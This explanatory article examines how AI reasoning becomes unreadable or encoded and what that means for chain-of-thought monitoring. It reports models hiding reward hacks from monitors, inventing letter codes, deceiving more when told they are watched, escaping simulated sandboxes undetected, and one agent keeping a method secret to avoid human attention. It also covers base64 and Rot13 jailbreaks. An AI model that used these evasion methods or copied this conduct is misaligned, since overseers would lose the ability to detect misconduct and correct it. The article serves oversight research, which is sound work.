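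It is uncertain how much Astra can do without written reasoning. The researchers estimated its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

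Astra did so well that the test could not measure it properly. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, and fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tasks gave an implausible horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Requiring success 80% of the time reduces the horizon to about a minute and a half. An agent that has to get several unwritten steps right in a row would need to meet something like that stricter standard.

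Readers of the analysis disagreed about its implications. One pointed out that a person needs only a few minutes to think of harmless-looking ways to explore an escape, and that an agent on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too short for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, but doubted that companies would monitor competently.

Models are also gaining control over what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this control as low across frontier reasoning models. In November, OpenAI found that training on model-generated text can increase it. AISI measured an improvement in models' ability to leave specified content out of their reasoning on request, which is simpler than enciphering it and leaves no odd string for a detector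 to find.

Astra's reasoning has become less informative even without such an instruction. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's chains of thought are often shorter, omit or weaken evidence that a monitor needs, and are more often "empty or nearly empty". OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused this, and linked it to the model's ability to do tasks without putting them into words. According to AISI, OpenAI's agents also write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

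An overseer would be much less able to detect sabotage without readable reasoning, whether the reasoning turns into cipher or disappears. In the September analysis, Astra also acted as a monitor looking for sabotage, with a threshold that gave false alarms on 1.5% of innocent cases. It caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, but only 54% with the actions alone. The likelihood ratio of an alarm fell from 66 to 36.

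In one of AISI's December tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, managed 32%.

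The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated series of actions. AISI considers monitoring most useful against this kind of misbehaviour, which is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. However, it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own.

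## Experiments on training that rewards clean-looking reasoning

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers either told a model to disguise its reasoning or trained it on examples of how to do so. But a code might also emerge from ordinary reinforcement learning if a developer rewards a model for good results and penalises it for what it writes in its chain of thought. A developer whose monitor keeps finding plans to cheat there might penalise those plans in the hope of stopping the cheating, or because customers may prefer reasoning without them.

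### Why a penalty can hide cheating instead of stopping it

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which GPT-4o monitored a stronger reasoning model's chain of thought and caught it reward hacking. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with more of it the agents kept hacking and learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning. The best-known nickname for training against a detector comes from thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

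An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, because some problems are too hard, while a hack always earns 1 before any penalty. The developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the monitor catches a hack.

| Strategy | Share of hacks caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | – | 0.60 |
| Hacking and writing about it | 95% | 0.53 |
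| Hacking without writing about it | 10% | 0.95 |

With the penalty, open hacking earns less reward than honest work, but silent hacking earns more than either. Honest work would earn the most only if the monitor caught more than 80% of silent hacks. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but each false alarm would also take more reward away from honest work, and the model could respond by hiding its hacks better.

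The example also suggests why light training can help. Reinforcement strengthens only what a model has already tried, so honest work remains the best strategy the model has found until it happens to hack without mentioning the hack.

None of this determines how the model gets past the monitor. It might still work out the hack in writing but encode the reasoning, or it might leave the hack out of the text altogether. An overseer could find an encoded string only in the first case.

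### Codes that nobody taught

Skaf and colleagues set out to produce the first outcome in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, tasks that it did much better with written working, and penalised words that the working would normally contain. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1. The penalty was:

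```
penalty = 1 − e^(−k × n)

n = number of banned strings in the reasoning (later additions to the list count slightly less)
k = 0.2 for multiplication, 0.075 for coin flips
```

In the coin task, the penalty was about 0.07 points for one banned string, 0.53 for ten and 0.95 for forty. It could never exceed 1, which kept it from overwhelming the reward for a correct answer. The model also lost 2 points if its response was 30 tokens or fewer. Without that rule, it could have avoided the banned-string penalty by writing almost nothing.

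The first task was to multiply two numbers, such as 234 and 789. When the researchers banned the asterisk, the model wrote "times". When they banned seven strings, including "times" and "x", it switched to "\cdot", a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. After they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a character that looks like an asterisk but has a different number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A human reader would have understood all of these substitutes, which went undetected only because the monitor was a program that searched for exact strings.

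The substitutes in the coin task were more arbitrary. The model was told which side a coin started on and whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before, and had to name the final side. The researchers first penalised "Heads" and "Tails", then "Head" and "Tail", and finally the letters H and T. In one successful run, the model wrote R for heads and L for tails. In other runs, it settled on S and D, or P and D.

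Skaf and colleagues then checked whether the model was using these letters to solve the puzzle. They wrote the beginning of its reasoning themselves and let it continue, on 320 puzzles:

| Beginning of the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 98% |
| "- Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "- Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "- Flip 1: L" | 55% |

A letter imposed this way is wrong about half the time. Each state depends on the previous one, so an error in the first state should carry through to the answer, and a model that relied entirely on the letters would score about 50%. The researchers also read the outputs and saw the model continue from the false state. The letters therefore held information the model needed, unlike the full stops in Karpov's experiment.

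However, the model had trouble finding a code. Only one of the three final coin runs succeeded within six hours, even after a lot of tuning. Training went faster when the prompt suggested substitute words or when the researchers added ready-made solutions to the training data. They take this as weak evidence that current models struggle to discover arbitrary codes without help.

A third experiment tested whether a model that learned to replace penalized names would also replace unfamiliar ones. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed, and lost reward for writing certain characters' names in its reasoning. The researchers also tested it on stories with names that had never appeared in training. Substitutes became more common in both sets of stories almost as soon as the penalties began, so the model had learned more than a list of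 replacements. It used initials, nicknames, lower-case spellings, Chinese and sometimes the name "Raz", regardless of the character.

This last result is less clear than the coin experiment. The researchers identified the substitutes by hand, and their categories included nonsense syllables and missing spaces. Some of these may reflect confused reasoning rather than a code. In one sample the model's reasoning treated a character's name as a typing error, and in another it raised the possibility that "Mixology" was a person. The researchers did not repeat the test of imposing false states. However, the model's answers got worse as it stopped using names and recovered as the substitutes appeared, which suggests that it was using the substitutes.

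An early version of the experiment also showed that the form of a code can be accidental. The prompt asked for answers in lower case, and the model began writing names in lower case too, so the string search missed them. The researchers removed the instruction from later prompts.

### Cheating left out of the reasoning

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained open models on a joint reward for doing the task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The models could solve the task honestly in one setting, a collection of basic programming problems called *MBPP*, but could earn the reward only by hacking in the other, called Largest Island. They learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave, as Baker and colleagues had found on OpenAI's private systems. Hacking a programming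 test may not require any written reasoning.

The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations while it wrote its reasoning. The probes still caught most of the hacks after the model had learned to fool the monitor. When the model hacked, its activations during the reasoning also diverged from those during the answer. An overseer with access to the model's internals could therefore recover some of what the text left out. The overseer would also need to know the probes' false positive rate, because a probe that flagged everything would catch every hack.

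*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes the same failure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MBPP. When the reward depended only on the visible tests, the model learned to pass them with code that failed a hidden set. Adding a reward from a monitor delayed this hacking, but the model eventually paired the same kind of code with reasonable-looking reasoning. Replacing the monitor with one from a different company made little difference, even though the new monitor rejected some plausible reasoning that the old one had accepted.

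### Google's accidental penalty

These were deliberate experiments on small models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. It gives the case as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account from the accompanying safety report, which describes a small run that was not part of any production model.

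| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacks were about as common at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though one pair of runs is not enough to estimate how large the effect usually is.

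An overseer who judged this model by its vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. But the model did not stop discussing its hacks. Suppose that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, and they would divide as follows:

```
            mentioned    not mentioned
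start          89             11
end            80             46
```

On that assumption, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The much larger drop in hacking terms would then be mainly due to the model using fewer of them for each hack it discussed. A monitor based on meaning could still have caught at most 64% of the hacks at the end, compared with 89% at the start, but a keyword search would have caught considerably fewer.

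### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Like Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally graded chains of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some of the models that scored attempts during OpenAI's training could see the chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

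OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had read an early draft of OpenAI's account, mostly agreed that the training probably did little harm. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

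Training might still have removed rare remarks without anyone noticing. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 15 attempts per million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to omit such remarks without any change in its monitorability score. Even a tiny fraction of frontier training may exceed the amount of training used in nearly all published experiments. The reviewer put the chance that OpenAI's models had learned to suppress remarks like these at perhaps 3%.

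Even in that case, the reviewer expected the reasoning to reveal most harmful actions. The developer would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. Later models might learn the same omissions, because companies train them partly on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises that possibility for Anthropic's models too.

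### Clean reasoning without a penalty on it

A model's chain of thought may leave things out even if no grader ever sees it, because training on outputs can also affect the chain of thought. Redwood Research thinks this effect may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the chain of thought.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained on rewards that conflicted with their instructions. In one task, where the instructions set a word limit but the reward favoured something else, the trained models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mainly about staying within the limit. In other cases the reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The monitor's errors were mostly missed hacks, and it did better when the models still wrote a draft answer in their reasoning, where the excess length was visible. In a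 task where the reward favoured answers from a particular model, the reasoning rarely mentioned that bias, and a stronger monitor caught no more of it.

Telling a model about the monitor can have a similar effect. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on invented documents saying that someone monitors their chain of thought. On a deception task, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then deceived without detection in 25.7% of cases, up from 1.7%. The model often replaced explicit discussion of a product's defect with general thoughts about what to tell the user. The effect was smaller on a harder task, stealing a credential, where the model needed its reasoning more.

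Across eight models, those with more control over the style and content of their reasoning were better at this kind of evasion (correlation 0.80). Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Omissions are more common than codes

In all of these cases except Skaf and colleagues' experiments, the resulting text looked like ordinary prose with something left out, or there was very little text. The setup in those experiments favoured codes because the tasks required written working, the researchers penalised very short responses, and the monitor could not understand a substitute that any person would recognise.

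A monitor that reads reasoning for its meaning would probably notice a block of base64 but not an innocent-sounding paragraph, so training against it favors innocent-sounding text over obvious encoding. Omission is also easier to learn than a code. Training only has to make certain remarks less likely, whereas a useful code requires the model to write something new and interpret it correctly later. Codes should therefore be most likely when a model can't complete a task without writing out its reasoning and the penalty falls on something that reasoning has to include. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, fewer tasks will require it.

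One objection is that a subtle code would look like an omission. If a model used the choice between two harmless phrases to keep track of a planned hack, its reasoning would look like normal prose to a monitor. The probes in the ICML study could show that the model still had information about the hack, but not whether it had stored any of it in the wording. Paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the behaviour changed would help to distinguish a code from an omission. Until someone does that for a given model, it is safer to conclude only that training against a monitor has produced little visible encoding.

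Training that rewards clean-looking reasoning weakens clean reasoning as evidence of good behavior more than it strengthens encoded strings as evidence of concealment. A model trained against a monitor is likely to have kept whatever misconduct that monitor misses. If the same monitor then flags nothing, that is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well than it would have been before training.

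### Whether to penalise encoding

A developer who finds unexplained base64 or shorthand in a model's reasoning may want to train it away. The results above are mostly about penalties on content. A penalty on form is different in principle, because a model that may not use base64 can still write the same thing in English. If the model encoded the text only out of habit, it would receive just as much reward for plain writing and have no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

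There are also practical arguments for such a penalty. It could make transcripts easier to read and spare reviewers many false alarms. If models find codes slowly and need long practice to reason well in them, early pressure might also prevent a private code from becoming useful. Skaf and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has already used rewards for coherence in its training. Doing nothing also has risks, because other pressures can make reasoning less readable. *Monitoring Monitorability* mentions penalties on length, which encourage a model to compress what it writes. Some reasoning also becomes illegible in ordinary training.

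Developers usually do not know why a model encodes its text. If the encoding hides a rewarded hack from a monitor, penalising the encoding gives the model a reason to hide the hack another way. In the multiplication task, each longer list of banned strings led to another substitute, and the last was a character that a person could barely tell from the original. Banning base64, which anyone can spot and decode, could similarly lead to a substitute that is much harder to notice. The habit of hiding things might also spread, as the substitutes for names did. Skaf and colleagues warn that penalising something as trivial as swearing might teach a model to evade monitors on more serious matters.

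A penalty also uses up the detector. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, training removes 95% of the encoding from concealing and innocent transcripts alike, and the agents conceal things just as often as before:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing transcripts flagged | 20 | 1 |
| Other transcripts flagged | 19,998 | about 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 |
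| Concealing transcripts missed | 80 | 99 |

A flag is still as strong a sign of concealment as before, and reviewers have far less to read, but they miss 19 of the 20 cases that encoding would have led them to. The developer might mistake the drop in flags for an improvement in the model's behaviour. False positives are another problem, because detectors that flag hashes and file paths would penalise an agent for ordinary work.

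On balance, the case against rewarding clean-looking reasoning is stronger where the encoding might help the model earn reward. Removing the reason for the encoding is safer. For example, an agent has no reason to encode a script if its tool accepts line breaks, and it has less reason to hide a hack if a programming task has better tests. Rewards on reasoning may also not all fail in the same way. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, a reward based on mutual information (a measure of how much one thing reveals about another) kept hacking substantially lower than a reward from a monitor did.

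A developer who penalises encoding anyway can limit the damage by keeping at least one detector out of training and by measuring misconduct from the model's actions. Google could tell that its penalty had backfired because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning, and compared them with a similar run without the penalty. The same comparison would show whether a model that stopped writing base64 had also stopped doing whatever the base64 might have hidden.

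## Unreadable reasoning with no sign of a motive to hide

Models with nothing obvious to hide also write reasoning that people struggle to follow. A model working on a chemistry question may insert stray foreign words or repeat "illusions" for several lines, then answer in good English. Most of the evidence points to mundane causes, even though such text can look like a secret code.

### A study of 14 models, and a correction

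The best-known attempt to measure this is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), whose author posts online as Jozdien. He compared 14 models, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade how hard their reasoning was to follow. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, the reasoning of larger ones tended to be harder to read, and legibility fell as questions got harder.

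Jozdien also tested whether the illegible parts mattered. Cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models got some use from text that no monitor could follow. The paper listed steganography as a possible explanation, along with leftover tokens and other side effects of training.

In April 2026, nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, showed that much of the R1 result probably came from a faulty server. Anyone can download R1, so many companies host copies of it. Jozdien had used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such hosts, and his R1 requests had gone to one called Targon. The researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, but used a host called Novita:

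| R1's results | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts scoring 3 or more | 79% | 33% |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

Both hosts appear to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision is unlikely to explain the difference. The Targon copy also did worse at the task, getting 78% of the questions where its reasoning had been least legible wrong, compared with 48% for the Novita copy. Jozdien replied that this was convincing and that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. He added that the grader had given some high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another post from that month, also describes trouble reproducing the behaviour in open models and the limits of using a model as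 the judge.

It is unclear how many of the paper's findings are still valid. Jozdien thinks the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host, but he isn't sure. The readable final answers are also a little puzzling if the server caused the unreadable reasoning, because nostalgebraist had seen badly configured copies of R1 produce gibberish in their answers too.

The 53% drop is hard to interpret for a different reason. Cutting the reasoning short removes the illegible words, but it also removes tokens that might have helped regardless of their content, as Karpov's full stops sometimes did. In an informal follow-up with QwQ, less legible reasoning was associated with more correct answers, but the association disappeared after the researcher controlled for length. Jozdien and nostalgebraist agreed that illegible text might be better than no text but worse than plain English.

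A discussion under *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider* describes Claude Opus 4.6 inserting words such as "cliff" and "pigeons" between attempts at a numerical answer. This happened when requests went through OpenRouter but not when they went directly to Anthropic. An overseer who finds stray words should check which server produced them and run the same request elsewhere before looking for a hidden code.

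### Clipped reasoning in OpenAI's agents

A faulty server cannot explain the terse style of OpenAI's recent agents. METR worked on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research and published some of the raw reasoning of agents that had used the unsanctioned message board. Much of it reads like hurried notes. One agent, after noting that an attack was outside the scope of its task, wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent left out a few words, but the meaning is clear, and it admits misconduct. An agent using shorthand to hide its intentions is unlikely to have written that.

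Other passages depend much more on context. One agent wrote "Is violating single writer worse than missing?", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that the team of agents had let only one member write to a shared store, and that a file had disappeared from it. Another agent wrote "HMAC already likely raw, so no benefit unless seed differs". HMAC was the method the agents had used to work out the benchmark's secret answers, but a reader who knows this still has to guess what "raw" means.

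The investigators sometimes had to guess too. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 raw snippets, so they paraphrased the others, using angle brackets for the parts they were unsure of. In one paraphrase, an agent decides to "proceed with unknown task". They left out another passage because a paraphrase would have suggested more certainty than they had. Elsewhere, they thought an agent was planning to tamper with its own submission, but warned that it might instead have meant to intercept commands from the scoring system.

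One ambiguous phrase that bears directly on concealment comes from an agent that considered keeping a method off the message board "to avoid swarm and service patch". Taken literally, the phrase means the agent was worried that other agents would draw attention to the weakness and someone would then fix the software. METR thought a fix was unlikely in the time available and suggested that "service patch" might have meant human responses more broadly. On that reading, the agent was trying to avoid human attention.

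### Where the odd text comes from

Training that rewards correct results can also reinforce the use of words that did not contribute to them. If a model happens to write "overshadow" in a few successful solutions, it may start writing the word more often. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about chains of thought, compares this to how a language drifts when nothing keeps it stable.

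The phrases that OpenAI's o3 model repeats fit this explanation well. They make the text longer, so they cannot be an attempt at brevity, and o3 seems unable to explain them. When someone asked it to work out what a string of these words meant, it tried initial letters, word lengths and shifted alphabets, found nothing, and then began repeating the string. Bronson Schoen objects that a model might be able to use a word in its reasoning even if it cannot explain that word when a user shows it. That is possible, but it would be odd for a code's only user not to recognise it.

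According to the same discussion, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text, and the odd words were more common on science questions than in tests designed to tempt the model into scheming. One would expect the opposite if the words were a means of concealment, so an odd word in o3's reasoning is, if anything, slight evidence against scheming. However, science questions may require long reasoning, in which such words build up.

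Pressure to be brief explains METR's snippets better. Many developers penalise long reasoning, and dropping articles and pronouns is an easy way to save tokens while keeping the meaning. Schoen compares o3's reasoning before its safety training to the notes on his phone, which he writes in a shorthand that has changed over the years and that nobody else could read. A model's shorthand need not be very efficient, because the model may be copying the look of human shorthand.

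There is clearer statistical evidence of language mixing. The discussion quotes the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's report on its tests of that coding model. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, as they do when a bilingual person switches languages mid-sentence. A translation program could recover their meaning, so mixing alone hides very little. But the foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so some of them may be another symptom of whatever causes the loops.

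The best evidence that models really use some odd terms comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which Schoen co-wrote. It tracked the words o3 used during the part of its training meant to improve its abilities. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but became more common and referred more often to something outside the scenario that might be observing or scoring the model. "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, came to stand for almost anything to do with testing or AI safety.

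These words behave like vocabulary, since they turn up in similar contexts with related meanings. They are harder to notice than "disclaim illusions", and the researchers needed extensive manual review to find them. Nothing suggests that o3 chose them to mislead anyone, and it also wrote about rewards and hidden tests in plain words. But a program that searched the reasoning for "monitor" or "evaluation" would have missed some passages where o3 was reasoning about being watched.

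A fully private language would be much harder to develop. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a researcher rewarded a small model for solving maths problems with reasoning that did not look like human mathematics. The model sometimes fooled the monitor that checked this. After the researcher strengthened the monitor, the model trained for about 4,000 steps and wrote roughly a billion tokens without finding reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. A larger model might succeed, but the result makes it less likely that ordinary training produces useful gibberish by accident.

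### Whether drift is the default

Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree about what happens if developers do nothing to keep reasoning readable. Schoen expects the meanings of words to drift. He cites o3, and R1-Zero, whose reasoning was so muddled that DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, on readable examples. He suspects Claude's tidy English results from pressure on its chain of thought, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

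According to nostalgebraist, o3 is the exception, since models from many other companies write far more readable reasoning. Some of them are more capable than o3, so he argues that strange language can't be necessary for good performance. He also complains that Schoen's view is hard to test, because illegible reasoning counts as evidence for it, while legible reasoning can always be attributed to some undisclosed countermeasure. The one countermeasure they both know something about is OpenAI's safety training, which used examples of reasoning. It had the wrong effect, as o3's repetitive loops became much more common after it.

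Current evidence suggests that the amount of drift depends heavily on details of training that outsiders rarely know. The disagreement affects how much an overseer can rely on readable reasoning. If Schoen is right, clean English may indicate that training has shaped the text, and such training can also remove admissions of misconduct. Odd wording would then be mildly reassuring, because it would suggest that nobody had tidied up the reasoning.

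### Two earlier false alarms

People have mistaken strange machine text for a secret language before. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to negotiate over dividing books, hats and balls. When two bots learned by bargaining with each other, their English decayed into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", because the reward depended on the deal, not the grammar. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they held one of the two fixed during training, which kept the other closer to English. Several news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible and said that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI.

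The second case involved DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from written descriptions. It was bad at spelling and often put nonsense words in its pictures. In 2022, Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin typed some of these words back in and reported that they had meanings, which they described as a hidden vocabulary. For instance, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds.

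The researcher Benjamin Hilton tried the phrases and found that many did not keep their supposed meanings. One that supposedly meant insects produced sea creatures when he asked for it as a 3D render. The bird phrase was more reliable, perhaps because it resembles the Latin names of bird families. DALL-E 2 was therefore responding to fragments of the words, which it could do without having devised its own vocabulary.

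Hilton's test would also work on a chain of thought. If a strange word carries a meaning, it should keep roughly the same meaning in new contexts, and replacing it with the proposed translation should not change the model's behaviour much. "Watchers" keeps its meaning across contexts fairly well, but the repeated "illusions" do not.

### What illegibility costs when nothing is hidden

Unreadable reasoning makes review slower and less certain even if every strange passage is innocent. METR's team found the reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, and they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Those agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case failed to spell out that an action was plainly malicious. The investigators struggled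 to check this work because both the transcripts and the reports on them were hard to follow. Clearer reasoning would have let people check more of it themselves, though it would not have made the agents under review behave any better.

Reasoning may become less legible as models improve. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, examined 90,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and found that the best-performing models produced some of the least legible reasoning. They also found that reward models, which score outputs during training, do not inherently score legible text higher. A developer that uses a smaller, more trusted model as a monitor may therefore be giving the monitor the reasoning it is least able to follow.

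Innocent gibberish also makes a real code harder to find. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that strange words appear in half of the transcripts where an agent is hiding something. If they appear in only 1% of innocent transcripts, a strange word has a likelihood ratio of 50 and is worth investigating. If training has left them in 40% of innocent transcripts, the ratio falls to 1.25 and a strange word is almost no evidence of concealment, even though the agent that is hiding something has not changed its behaviour.

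Unreadable reasoning also weakens safety tests, because many of them depend on reading why a model did something. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported that training had cut covert actions by o3 from 13% of cases to 0.4%. It cautioned that the results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and that the field was unprepared for opaque reasoning in models that know when they are being tested. If the reasoning is unreadable, an overseer can still see that a model behaved well in a test, but is much less likely to learn whether it did so only because it thought someone was watching.

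## Encoded requests and replies in jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, someone other than the model usually supplies the encoding. A user may write a forbidden request in cipher, or ask for the answer in one, hoping that neither the model's safety training nor a filter will recognise it. The encoding can also come from a web page or file that the model reads during another task. If the model then replies in base64, it is following an instruction, so the reply is primarily evidence about the source of that instruction.

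Nearly every model that complies with a request to reply in base64 will write base64, whether or not it has anything of its own to hide. The likelihood ratio of the encoded reply as evidence of concealment by the model is therefore close to 1. The request makes it more likely that the user is trying to get round a safeguard, though programmers, students and puzzle fans also ask for encoded text. An overseer who counted encoded jailbreak replies as cases of models hiding things would greatly overestimate how often models do so.

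### Why safety training missed encoded text in 2023

The examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests are much less varied than its pretraining data. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that pretraining therefore gives a model abilities that its safety training doesn't cover, a problem they called mismatched generalization. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably learned base64 during pretraining, but its safety training probably contained hardly any. It could therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

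The test used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. "Unclear" replies include those where the model did not understand the request.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain English | Harmful answers, base64 | Unclear replies, base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was no more likely to give a harmful answer in base64 than in plain English, but only because it could rarely read the requests. Rot13 protected the stronger models similarly, since 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's were unclear. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow Rot13, and newer models do reason well in it.

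Their explanation rests on indirect evidence, because neither company had published its training data. They also judged only whether a reply answered the request, not how good the answer was. But their main recommendation, that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, still holds.

### What has changed since

Handa, Zhang and colleagues say in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that safety training probably now includes common encodings such as base64. They also found that stronger reasoning has made some models better able to follow unfamiliar ciphers, many of which developers cannot cover in advance.

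Reasoning can also help models refuse encoded requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training that teaches reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules and has them think about those rules before answering. A model that decodes a request in its chain of thought can then check it against the rules like any other request. In OpenAI's own example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, a user asked in encrypted text for help with something illegal, and the model decoded the message, identified the rules the request would break and declined. One example doesn't show how often this works, but it does show that a transcript full of cipher text may record a model behaving well. A monitor that flagged all decoding would flag that transcript.

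Results for smaller open models are mixed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes base64 as having limited effect on two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, although 21% and 18% of their replies to 150 harmful requests passed a modest threshold for harmfulness. None of the models tested could decode Rot13, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could not decode base64 either. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model's failure to answer a request it cannot decode is not evidence that its safety training covers encoded text.

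### How Anthropic's classifiers treat text they cannot read

Developers no longer rely on the model's own training alone. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two extra models that Anthropic trained to guard Claude. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads Claude's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and used a language model to turn it into training examples, many of them translated, reworded or disguised.

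The input classifier can block a cipher without decoding it. Sharma and colleagues trained it to block any attempt to set up coded communication, or to make the reply unintelligible to someone who has not seen the request. Its instructions are to flag lessons in a cipher or a new language "regardless of the actual content", and to flag anything completely unintelligible so that Anthropic can investigate. The researchers gave similar instructions to a model they used as a comparison for the output classifier.

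Flagging unreadable text as harmful is sensible for a classifier that may be less capable than the model it guards, because it would otherwise have to let through whatever it could not read. But the classifier then gives the same "harmful" label to a child teaching Claude a secret alphabet and to someone disguising a question about nerve gas. The number of flags is therefore weak evidence of what the encoded messages contained. An overseer who wants to learn from the flags should record "unreadable" and "harmful" separately.

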